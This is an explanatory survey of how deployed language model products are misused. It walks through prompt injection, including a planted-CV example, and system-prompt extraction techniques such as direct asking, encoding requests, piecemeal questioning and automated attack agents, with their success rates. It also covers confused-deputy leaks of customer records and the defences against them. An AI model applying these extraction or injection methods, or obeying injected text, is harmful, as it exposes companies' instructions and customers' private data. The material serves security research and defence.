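# Misuse of Deployed Language Models: Extracting Restricted Information, Producing Damaging Content and Automating Use at Scale

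## How a language model product works and what counts as misusing it

Misuse of a deployed language model means deliberately using a product built on it against the purpose for which the company offers it. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which fragment is likely to come next and adding one. After training on a great deal of writing, and then on examples of helpful conversation, it can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Companies use these models in support chats, search boxes and paid programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send text to the model. Most users want what the company is offering, but a minority want the product's hidden instructions, other customers' records, a screenshot that would embarrass the company, or millions of words of free text on unrelated subjects.

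A language model product usually involves two companies. The *model provider* trains the model and sells access to it. The *deploying company* builds a product on the model and offers it under its own name. One company can do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When the two are separate, the deploying company pays for use of the model and bears the embarrassment of any misuse, but normally only the provider can retrain the model.

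### One question to a shop's assistant

Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop types into the support chat, "My boots are too small. Can I still send them back?"

Before sending the customer's message to the model, the shop's software puts a *system prompt* in front of it, a set of instructions that the customer normally never sees. They might tell the model to speak for the shop, stick to shoes and promise no refund outside the returns policy. The software also adds descriptions of *tools*, which are functions it runs when the model's output calls for them. Common tools include an order lookup, a function for changing profile details and one that sends customers a transcript of their chat (Heaton, 2026, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*).

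The next step is *retrieval*, in which the software searches the shop's help pages for passages close in meaning to the question and adds the best matches, in this case the returns policy. The system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved passages make up the *hidden context*, which is everything the model reads that the customer does not see.

The model runs only at this point. The policy allows thirty days, but the text doesn't include the delivery date, so the model writes a request for the order lookup in a fixed format. The shop's software looks up the order, adds the date to the text and runs the model again, and this time the model answers in plain English. Many products check that answer before showing it, often with a classifier, which is a separate model or rule that labels text as acceptable or not. In *AI Insights*, guidance updated in March 2026, the UK government tells builders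 to examine and sanitise every response before returning it.

Finally, the shop pays for the request. Providers charge by the *token*, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The customer's question is only about 15 tokens long, but if the hidden context runs to 3,000 tokens and the model processes it twice, the shop pays for more than 6,000 tokens of input (less any discount for repeated text). The customer pays nothing. The gap is larger for products with more tools. Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that a single request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations in the background.

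### Why a rule in the prompt does not bind

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that the developer supplies a list of separate messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content, and a template turns the list into one formatted sequence. In the format that OpenAI documents for developers, special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and which role it belongs to. These markers are part of the same sequence as the text they label, so the model receives the shop's rules and the user's text in one stream, distinguished only by their labels.

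In its API reference, OpenAI defines the system message as instructions that the model "should follow, regardless of messages sent by the user". "Should" is accurate because training makes a model likely to obey these instructions, but no mechanism prevents it from disobeying them.

The order lookup shows the difference between influence and enforcement. If the shop's software gives the lookup the logged-in customer's identity, and the database returns only that customer's orders, no wording in the chat can extract a stranger's address, because ordinary code outside the model does the check. If instead the lookup accepts any order number, and the only safeguard is a system prompt instruction to be discreet, the model may still reveal the address.

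*Prompt injection* is text written to make a model follow the writer's instructions instead of the deploying company's. The name dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that the comparison is misleading. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database can never treat data as a command. A language model has no such separation. Inside it, David C wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". The post likens the model to a deputy with privileges whom an outsider can always, in principle, confuse into using them. It recommends limiting what a confused model can do, and perhaps not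 using a language model at all in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker places text in a document or web page that the model reads, and need not take part in the conversation. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. A shop's assistant that reads product reviews or complaint tickets can be attacked in the same way.

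Developers try to mark off untrusted text with role labels, delimiters and written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes these as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how reliably role labels determine which role a model assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell the labels apart. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the label's effect on that activity. The researchers then gave models text that sounded like a user but carried the label for tool output. In three models the probes still rated it as user text, at 79 to 88 percent. Across 1,000 attempts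 to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data, the attack worked 2 percent of the time where the probes found the least role confusion and 70 percent where they found the most.

Training has still made models more resistant to some attacks. When Ye and colleagues tried standard injections on an agent that was summarising a web page, the injections succeeded 2 percent of the time or less against every model but one. They contrast this with earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded close to 100 percent of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may therefore still fail against the new ones a determined person will write.

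### Where misuse begins and ends

A user misuses a language model product when they deliberately use it in a way that conflicts with the company's purpose in deploying it. By that standard, a customer who asks a shoe shop's AI assistant for help with algebra homework is misusing it, although this only becomes a problem for the company when thousands of people do it.

An honest error by the model is not misuse. If the assistant tells the customer she has sixty days to claim a refund when the policy allows thirty, the shop has a problem, but no one attacked the assistant. It would be misuse if she had spent an hour steering the assistant toward that promise so that she could demand the refund, even though the assistant's answer might be identical. Intent is hard to judge from a chat log, which is one reason companies penalise some innocent people when they look for misuse.

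Attacks by third parties on a product's users also do not count as misuse of the product. The firm Podqi asked three chatbots ordinary shopping questions about some 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's, according to Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026). The people who build fake shops are the wrongdoers here, and the shopper bears the loss. Sometimes a company does the prompt injection itself. Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. It had sent them as part of its measures against abuse (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026).

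Testers who have permission to attack a product are not misusing it, even when they use the same methods as people who are. A good part of the public evidence comes from these testers. Heaton recounts how Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws. He found, for example, that a feature for emailing customers their chat transcripts could be used to send someone else a phishing message from the company's own address. Security firms, which have products to sell, also publish such findings. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) relays one from Rein Security about a major retailer.

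### What misusers want

Some people want information that the product should withhold. Curious users try to read the system prompt, often just because it is hidden. Competitors may want the design work in the prompt, or may want to partly copy the model's abilities by training their own model on its answers (*distillation*). Fraudsters want customer records.

Others want the product to write something that damages the company or somebody else. A critic or a prankster wants a screenshot of a well-known brand's assistant insulting the brand, and the content need not be illegal or dangerous to serve that purpose. A fraudster wants text to use on victims. De Ceukelaire's transcript trick shows that a company's own assistant can be a better source of such text than a general chatbot, because the message arrives from an address that the victim trusts.

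The remaining aim is to use a model in volume. If a shop's free assistant will also write code, someone can use it as a free coding model while the shop pays for the tokens. Access resellers make a business of this by selling use of a model through accounts or keys they control. A hostile user may only want to run up the operator's bill, an attack called *denial of wallet*.

These aims overlap. A competitor who copies a model by collecting its answers needs a great many of them, so the copying involves both extraction and automation.

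### Why repetition matters

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same request can fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 percent, 300 independent attempts give about a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and 69 attempts give an even chance. A defence that cuts *p* tenfold, to 0.1 percent, lowers the chance for 300 attempts to 26 percent, but an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts is back at 95 percent. Typing that many attempts by hand would take weeks, while a script may finish them in an afternoon.

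The value of a single success depends on the user's aim. One screenshot is enough to embarrass a company, no matter which customer took it, so *n* here is the total number of attempts by all customers. A reseller needs the product to work thousands of times a day, so a single success is useless to him.

Real attempts are not independent, so the chance of at least one success can be higher or lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give. Attackers learn from refusals, so *p* tends to rise as they continue. David C expects that an attacker will have to refine an attack, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of one. But some requests never work. If 1 percent of phrasings always succeed and the rest always fail, sending one randomly chosen phrasing 300 times gives a 1 percent chance of at least one success, while sending 300 different randomly chosen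 phrasings gives about a 95 percent chance.

Companies also ban users. If each attempt has a *p* = 1 percent chance of success and a shop closes an account after twenty suspicious attempts, the chance that an account succeeds at least once falls to 18 percent. A person with fifteen accounts can still make the original 300 attempts, unless the shop can tell that the same person is using all of them.

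### Where the security profession ranks these risks

The usual reference list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose top-ten lists security teams use to set priorities. Its third list for language model applications, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), appeared in August 2026.

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | Bearing on misuse |
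|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A method that serves every aim |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Extracting records |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Tools that do damage once the model goes wrong |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Little: tampered components |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Little: tampered training or retrieval data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Automated use, and copying a model |
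| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Little: mostly honest error |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Extracting instructions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Extraction through retrieval |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Unchecked output that reaches other software |

OWASP classifies some kinds of misuse differently. It counts an input as prompt injection if it alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even when a legitimate user typed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It puts model cloning under "unbounded consumption", the same category as outages and runaway bills. This edition of its list renames "system prompt leakage" as "hidden context exposure" and extends it to tool descriptions and retrieved policies. SC Media reported that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders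 will discover all hidden context, and so to keep passwords and keys out of it and never rely on it alone to enforce permissions.

Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgment. For 2026 the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used classifiers to pick out the 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of each ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this weighting because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data should not overturn it. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incident data differ widely.

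The vote and the incident record were very far apart on two entries. Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote, and on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and ended up seventh, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP explains that few clean cases of prompt injection reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent it. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if injection seldom did much harm, and the incident data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The voters are not disinterested either. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, notes that Steve Wilson, who co-led the list, is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. The ranking is best read as a survey of what professionals worry about, adjusted for evidence.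 On sensitive information disclosure, at least, the vote and the incident record agree closely.

Reputational damage has no entry of its own. Harmful content is listed as a possible effect of prompt injection, but a leading question alone can get an assistant to say something that embarrasses its owner. Such a case involves no software flaw, so a vulnerability database would have little reason to record it.

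## Extracting a product's hidden instructions

A shop's system prompt may contain its refund rules, the names of its tools, the topics the assistant must refuse and, if the developer was careless, a password. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often system prompts leak. They tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze, sending each application attack queries published by security communities, ten times per query. When no developer could confirm a leak, they counted one only if the application returned text with the same meaning at least seven times in ten and two researchers agreed. Between 81 and 93.5 percent of the applications leaked, depending on the platform.

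Every leaked prompt contained the application's working rules. Some also contained details of the application's workflows (5.1 percent), private documents (4.7 percent), the developer's personal details (2.9 percent) or credentials such as API keys (1.6 percent, or about 17 of the 1,064 applications that leaked). The developer of a popular travel planner had written the key for a mapping service into the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service on the developer's account.

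About 52 percent of the leaking applications had an instruction not to reveal the prompt. We can't judge how much the instruction helps without knowing how many of the applications that did not leak also had one.

### Why a model repeats its instructions

Users often have good reasons to ask a model to work with earlier text, such as summarizing the conversation or turning a pasted list into a table. The system prompt is part of the same sequence, so a request to summarize or reformat it looks much like these ordinary requests. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes leaks to two weaknesses in training. A request may come in a form that the model never learned to refuse, or it may make the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to keep information confidential.

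Yang and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside three small open models. For each token it writes, a language model computes how much weight to give every earlier token, which is called attention. The researchers compared the average attention on the developer's "do not reveal" instruction, A_def, with the average attention on the attacker's query, A_adv:

defence attention ratio = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

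They ran 200,000 combinations of system prompt, defensive instruction and attack on each model. The ratio tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, starting with the first token of the answer. The difference was close to zero early in the calculation and grew sharply at the softmax, the step that exponentiates raw scores to turn them into shares of attention. This is a correlation, though, and a model may attend to a query because it is going to comply with it.

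### From asking outright to guessing

The simplest method is a direct request. When Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its system prompt, it produced 6,973 tokens of instructions. Its subagents, which are helper models with their own prompts, refused at first but complied when the researchers told Claude Code to approach them less directly.

An attacker can also ask for the prompt in another language, an encoding or a file format, which makes disclosure look like a clerical task. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) tested this on seven models, most of them small or old. The researchers wrote 80 system prompts containing planted secrets and kept the 46 that the models did not reveal when asked directly. They then requested the same text in various formats and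 had a separate model judge whether any of it had leaked, including in part or in paraphrase. One common configuration-file format produced leak rates of 50 to 96 percent across the models, averaging about 75 percent, while Morse code averaged about 11 percent. The paper concludes that models treat structured formats as ordinary ways of writing out data and fail to detect the extraction attempt.

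In piecemeal questioning, the attacker spreads the request over a conversation. Each question seems harmless and builds on the last answer, and the attacker puts the answers together afterwards. GPT-5.2-codex, an OpenAI programming model, resisted Zheng and colleagues for as many as eleven turns in one run.

An attacker may be able to reconstruct a product's hidden instructions without getting the model to disclose them. Someone who asks a shop's assistant fifty ordinary questions will learn which topics it avoids and how it formats an answer, and can then write a prompt that would produce the same behaviour. A rule against revealing the prompt can't prevent this, but the reconstructed prompt is vague. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that infer a prompt from a model's answers to fixed questions,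 and found that they recovered less than 5 percent of the prompts' important terms on average.

### Measuring what came out

Li and colleagues write the problem as

y = f(LLM(x | θ))

where θ is the hidden system prompt, x is what the user sends and y is what the user gets to see. LLM(x | θ) is the model's full output given both texts, and f is whatever the product does to that output before showing it. In a plain chatbot f changes nothing. In an agent that operates a phone, f may discard the reasoning trace and the tool calls and leave only a tap on a button. The attacker chooses x, observes y and tries to build a copy of θ, called θ′.

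The usual scores for measuring the textual similarity of θ′ to θ can mislead. One of them, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Li and colleagues used it to score altered versions of an instruction for an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version telling the agent to *refuse* to do all three scored 84 out of 100 because nearly all the words matched, while one that kept the meaning but changed the wording and layout scored 27.

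They trust two other scores more. One compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other, structural keyword matching, is the share of the prompt's important terms, such as tool concepts and constraints, that appear in the copy. Both scores can mislead. Adding "refuse to" in front of an instruction reverses its meaning but removes none of its keywords. On six agents, the crudest attack recovered no structural keywords, yet its output scored between 53 and 63 out of 100 for sentence similarity, so a similarity of 60 does not mean that 60 percent of the prompt was extracted.

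A second measure is whether θ′ produces the same behaviour as θ. The researchers run one model with θ and then with θ′, ask it the same questions each time, and compare its answers or, for an agent, its actions. This should expose the reversed calendar instruction at once.

The third measure is usefulness for further attacks, which is the success rate of another attack with θ′ minus its success rate without θ′. Li and colleagues found that a prompt injection against a chatbot worked 13 percent of the time without an extracted copy of the prompt and 77 percent of the time with the best copy. But they also worded the injection differently in the two conditions, so the copy may not account for the whole increase. The injection still worked 41 percent of the time with a copy from a method that had recovered only 0.3 percent of the keywords, which suggests that the wording mattered a lot.

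### What "100 percent success" meant on frontier models

For their study of frontier models, first released in January 2026, Zheng and colleagues built JustAsk, an agent that runs extraction attacks without human help. It has 28 hand-written techniques, half for single messages and half for longer conversations, and ranks them by

r + √2 · √(ln N / n)

where r is a technique's success rate so far, n is how often the agent has tried it and N is the total number of attempts. The square-root term is large for techniques with few trials, so the agent keeps exploring instead of settling on the first one that works.

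The researchers ran JustAsk against 41 models through an API, with up to 20 attempts per model, and reported 100 percent success, meaning that repeated attempts and different techniques produced similar answers, with an average similarity of at least 0.7. They did not know the true prompt for most of these models. Only xAI's Grok gave actual prompt text. They rated 29 percent of the results as strong reconstructions with specific rules, and 68 percent as weak, with little beyond a basic identity and generic guidelines. A model called directly through an API may have no product prompt to reveal, so some of the weak results could describe how the model was trained to behave.

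Consistent answers can also be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one in repeated attempts.

The checks against known prompts are better evidence. JustAsk's version of the Grok prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the text that xAI had published. The scores for two open-source programming assistants were 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. After the source code of Claude Code leaked in March 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues compared it with their January extractions on a follow-up page, *System Prompt Open* (2026), and put the match at 85 to 95 percent. One extraction had missed a single forbidden command, while another had missed two whole sections and about 40 percent of the detailed rules on code style. The method evidently works on real products, but an extracted prompt may be incomplete.

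Asking a model once to reflect on its own guidelines was enough to extract the hidden instructions from 33 of the 41 models, and the other eight required longer conversations. Extraction took 4.8 turns on average for closed models, 2.4 for models with downloadable weights, and 1.3 for community-modified versions.

### Long prompts and filtered outputs

Many older experiments used prompts of a few sentences and let the attacker read everything the model wrote. Li and colleagues tested 150 prompts at five levels of complexity on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The simplest were personas of about 100 tokens, and the most complex were commercial prompts of 4,000 tokens or more with tools, logic and safety rules. A standard attack recovered less as the prompts grew more complex. It also did worse when software removed the reasoning and tool calls and returned only the final answer.

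Their own method, ExtraHerO, works through the prompt section by section. It starts with a template of what system prompts usually contain, compares it with what it has recovered so far, and asks about a part that is still missing. On the chatbot, it recovered an average of 31 percent of structural keywords, compared with 20 percent for the best older method.

The difference was larger on six agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers. The researchers put the attack text on a web page shown on the agent's screen, and the agent leaked its instructions by typing them. Most older attacks recovered no keywords, while ExtraHerO recovered between 4 and 77 percent, depending on the agent. It recovered the least from an agent whose prompt contained very long tool descriptions. Long prompts and filtering therefore make extraction harder and may be enough to stop published attacks.

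### Defences built around the prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its instructions, but results on how well this works seem to conflict. Zheng and colleagues tested it on four frontier models with known prompts and found that average similarity fell only from 0.719 to 0.676, and rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. Li and colleagues found that a similar instruction cut ExtraHerO's keyword recovery from 50 to 15 percent. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure, since sentence similarity in Li and colleagues' test fell only from 81 to 73. A plain instruction can apparently protect many of the specifics while the model still reveals the gist.

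More elaborate defensive instructions work better. Zheng and colleagues added a full catalogue of extraction techniques to the prompt, with advice on recognising them, and similarity fell to 0.587. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt's confidentiality clause as explicit, numbered rules that take priority over any user request. The average leak rate for the configuration-file format fell from about 75 to 37 percent. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 61 to 4 percent, but the rate for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, fell only from 89 to 54 percent.

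Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, turned the search for protective text into an optimisation problem. For a prompt P, they look for a suffix S that solves

minimise L(P + S), subject to U(P + S) ≥ τ

where L is how much of P leaks under attack, U is how well the model still does its job, and τ is the lowest acceptable quality. A language model proposes five suffixes, software scores them against 50 attacks and a set of ordinary questions, and the model writes five more after seeing the best scores. After ten rounds at most, the developer keeps the winner. The method needs only API access, so a deploying company can use it on a model it does not control.

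Jawad and Brunel also tested a filter that blocks any answer containing five consecutive words from the prompt. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against their application-style prompts, averaged over 59 attack templates the optimiser had not seen. In the "translated" columns, each attack also asked for the answer in another language.

| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, translated | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini, translated |
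|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 35 | 59 | 59 |
| "Do not reveal" instruction | 28 | not reported | 51 | not reported |
| Five-word output filter | 18 | 32 | 3 | 48 |
| Optimised suffix | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

The filter fails on translations because a French version of the prompt shares almost no five-word sequences with the English one. The optimised suffix works much better, but the averages make it look safer than it is. A rate of 5 percent over 59 templates means that an average of about three templates worked per prompt, and an attacker needs only one. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Jawad and Brunel do not promise that a suffix will stop kinds of attack missing from the optimisation.

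Yang and colleagues did test their defence, AREA, against attackers who adapt. AREA places a short series of trained numerical vectors after the "do not reveal" instruction to draw the model's attention back to it. On Llama 3.1 8B, AREA's leakage score was 1.4 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 6.1 for an instruction alone, and answer quality fell only from 7.6 to 7.1 out of 10. Two earlier methods that replace the readable prompt with learned numbers leaked slightly less, but answer quality dropped to 5.3 and 4.4. The researchers also trained the vectors to produce a refusal, so AREA's success doesn't show whether attention causes leaks. When they let an attacker use the true prompt to select queries, which no real attacker could do, the leaked text's similarity to the prompt rose to about 0.67 after 90 rounds, and most of that leakage was paraphrase.

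Another approach is to catch the query before the model answers it. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) append a sentence to the user's message, written as if the model were about to give its system prompt. Software reads the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence, and a very small neural network turns those probabilities into a risk score. Across eleven models, the chance that a randomly chosen attack of an unseen kind scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless query was between 94 and nearly 100 percent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the check added about 10 milliseconds. In the tests on system prompts, however, the harmless queries were factual questions from a public dataset. A customer's request to put the conversation so far into a table would be harder to tell from an attack. The check also requires the model's probabilities for its input. Whoever runs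 the model can read these, but a company deploying it may not be able to.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a system that examines whole sessions as well as single queries. It scores each query by itself, then links it to the most similar earlier one. Someone extracting a prompt tends to rephrase the same request, so a classifier examines any cluster that grows unusually large. In streams where a tenth of the queries were attacks, AdvGuard caught 91 to 100 percent of them and flagged at most 3.4 percent of legitimate queries. Real traffic would contain far fewer attacks. If one query in a thousand were an attack, flagging 3.4 percent of legitimate queries would produce over thirty false alarms for each attack caught.

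The session analysis starts only when a cluster reaches 30 queries. JustAsk needed fewer than three turns on average, so against a similar attacker AdvGuard would depend almost entirely on scoring single queries. Nayan and colleagues also exclude attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

### Property or public knowledge

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI tool for medical professionals, treats its system prompt as property. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. It accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to gain access and then prompting the assistant to reveal its instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). In its complaint, OpenEvidence quotes a Pathway co-founder as seeking a copy of the full prompt with examples. It filed similar suits that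 June against Doximity and Veracity Health. In the Doximity complaint, OpenEvidence calls the system prompt the product's "crown jewels", according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

In its motion to dismiss, Pathway Medical (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or properly alleged that anyone misappropriated one, and that the federal computer fraud statute does not apply to public websites. According to JD Supra, Pathway also argued that prompting a public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

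Hidden instructions are difficult to protect as trade secrets because the law does not cover information that outsiders can readily obtain by proper means. Gershenson and Pope (2026) point out in *Trade Secrets 2026* that a user with valid credentials can now get proprietary information just by asking for it. Companies respond by comparing their instructions to the source code of ordinary software, which can remain a trade secret after the compiled program goes on sale. That comparison seems stronger when a competitor lied to gain access and disguised its questions than when the assistant recites its prompt to anyone who asks.

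The courts have given little guidance so far. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway, and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It then settled with Veracity, leaving only the Doximity suit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

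OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. One example is a bank whose prompt limits customers' transfers to $5,000 a day. If the bank's own software enforces the limit, a customer who reads the prompt learns only the amount. If only the model enforces it, the bank has a serious problem even if the prompt never leaks. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules in a prompt through ordinary use.

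On security, the evidence strongly favours OWASP. Most of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested leaked under published attacks, and none of the defences above stops every attempt. A developer who writes a password into a prompt should expect it to leak. A prompt can still have commercial value, and a company can follow OWASP's advice while suing a rival that copies its work. But a lawsuit works only against someone the company can identify, and the value of a copied prompt is hard to estimate. The copy doesn't include the product's documents, tools or customers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage scores don't measure how much a stolen prompt would help someone clone an application.

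The platforms are divided too, although all six acknowledged the leaks that Yang and colleagues reported. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues don't fit well in a bounty programme because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

Some providers publish their prompts. xAI has put Grok's on GitHub, and anyone can read the prompts of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI in their source code. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote of a hidden prompt in OpenAI's API, "I want to know everything that is being fed into the model". Customers have reason to want this, because when their product misbehaves, they can't tell whether a hidden instruction added by someone else is the cause.

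Publishing a product's prompt gives attackers its refusal rules, though many could have extracted them anyway. Publication also doesn't prove that the running product uses the published text. Extraction can help to check this; for example, the prompt JustAsk extracted from Grok closely matched the published one.

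## Extracting private records and memorised text

A leaked system prompt mainly harms the company that wrote it, but a leaked delivery address or medical question harms a customer, who may never have used the assistant. The product may have retrieved that text from an order database or document store while answering, or the model may have memorised it during training. A company can put a permission check in front of a database but not in front of one customer's data in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, because the weights contain no separate entry for each customer.

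### One order, two designs

A support assistant has to serve every customer, so developers often give its software an account that can read every customer's orders. A customer has no such right but can send requests to a program that does. Security engineers call a program misled in this way a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the situation with a set R of permitted pairs, each made up of a party and a resource that party may use. The agent is a confused deputy when it fetches a resource for a user even though

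(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database gets everyone's salary just by asking the agent, which fetches the figures with its own administrative rights.

Suppose Ana has logged in to the shoe shop and asks its assistant where order 58213 is going. The order belongs to Ben. The shop's system prompt tells the model to discuss only the logged-in customer's orders, and the lookup tool accepts any order number. The model writes a request for the order, and the shop's software runs this query:

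`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = 58213`

The database returns Ben's name, address and purchases, and the software adds them to the model's input. After that, only the rule in the prompt protects Ben. The model may well follow it, but Ana can claim that Ben is her husband, or ask only whether the parcel is going to a particular street, and the model has only her words as evidence.

Now suppose the shop applies the restriction to the query. The software takes Ana's customer number, 1007, from her login session and runs this instead:

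`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = 58213 AND customer_id = 1007`

No row matches, so the model never receives Ben's address and can only answer that it finds no such order on Ana's account. But the customer number has to come from the login session, because if the model took it from the conversation, Ana could give Ben's number.

*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) measured how models behave when they have broad database rights and only a prompt restrains them. The benchmark uses invented company data in Salesforce, a system for managing customer records, and includes requests for other customers' contact details and orders, internal sales figures and confidential company knowledge. With an ordinary system prompt, the nine models refused between 0 and 2.1 percent of these requests when each came as a single message. Adding an instruction to decline raised the range to between 1.7 and 62.9 percent.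 GPT-4o mini refused most often, but its rate fell to 47.9 percent in conversations of several turns. The instruction also made some models worse at legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on customer-facing tasks, for example, fell from 38.8 to 33.1 percent.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. A request that is not refused also does not always lead to a leak, because the agent may fail to find the data. Still, even the model that refused most often refused fewer than two-thirds of the requests.

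At the DEF CON conference in 2025, the security firm Zenity attacked its own replica of a McKinsey customer-service agent, which it had connected to a test copy of Salesforce. The agent disclosed complete customer records, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. The attack harmed no real customers, and Zenity sells protection against such attacks.

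### Permission checks for documents and tools

Permissions are harder to enforce for a search through company documents than for an order, which has an obvious owner, because the search returns passages from many files with different permitted readers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce them. The developer can attach access labels to every passage and search only those the user may read. The developer can also keep restricted documents in a separate store, which gives strong separation but means duplicating some material. Or the software can search everything and remove forbidden passages before the model sees them. The third method is the easiest to build, but the book rates it insufficient on its own because one faulty filter can expose a document.

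*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes two systems that filter results after the search, in which an attacker who can send arbitrary queries may still recover text that the filter should hide. Giving each customer a physically separate index prevents this but requires running many indexes. The paper leaves open whether the attack would work through an application that allows only a few fixed kinds of query, as many support assistants do.

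*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, also concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. In one study it covers, row-level security cut leakage between customers from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. With this method, the database itself adds the ownership condition to every query. The zero count is weak evidence by itself, because a system with a true leak rate of 0.3 percent would show no leaks in 1,000 queries about one time in twenty. A better reason to trust row-level security is that the database applies the same condition however the user words the request.

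The condition depends on accurate labels, however. The survey found that some retrieval defences remain vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of the document labels are wrong. A filter that has to infer what a query is about does worse still. One caught only about 74 percent of what it should have when users left out the name of the project they were asking about.

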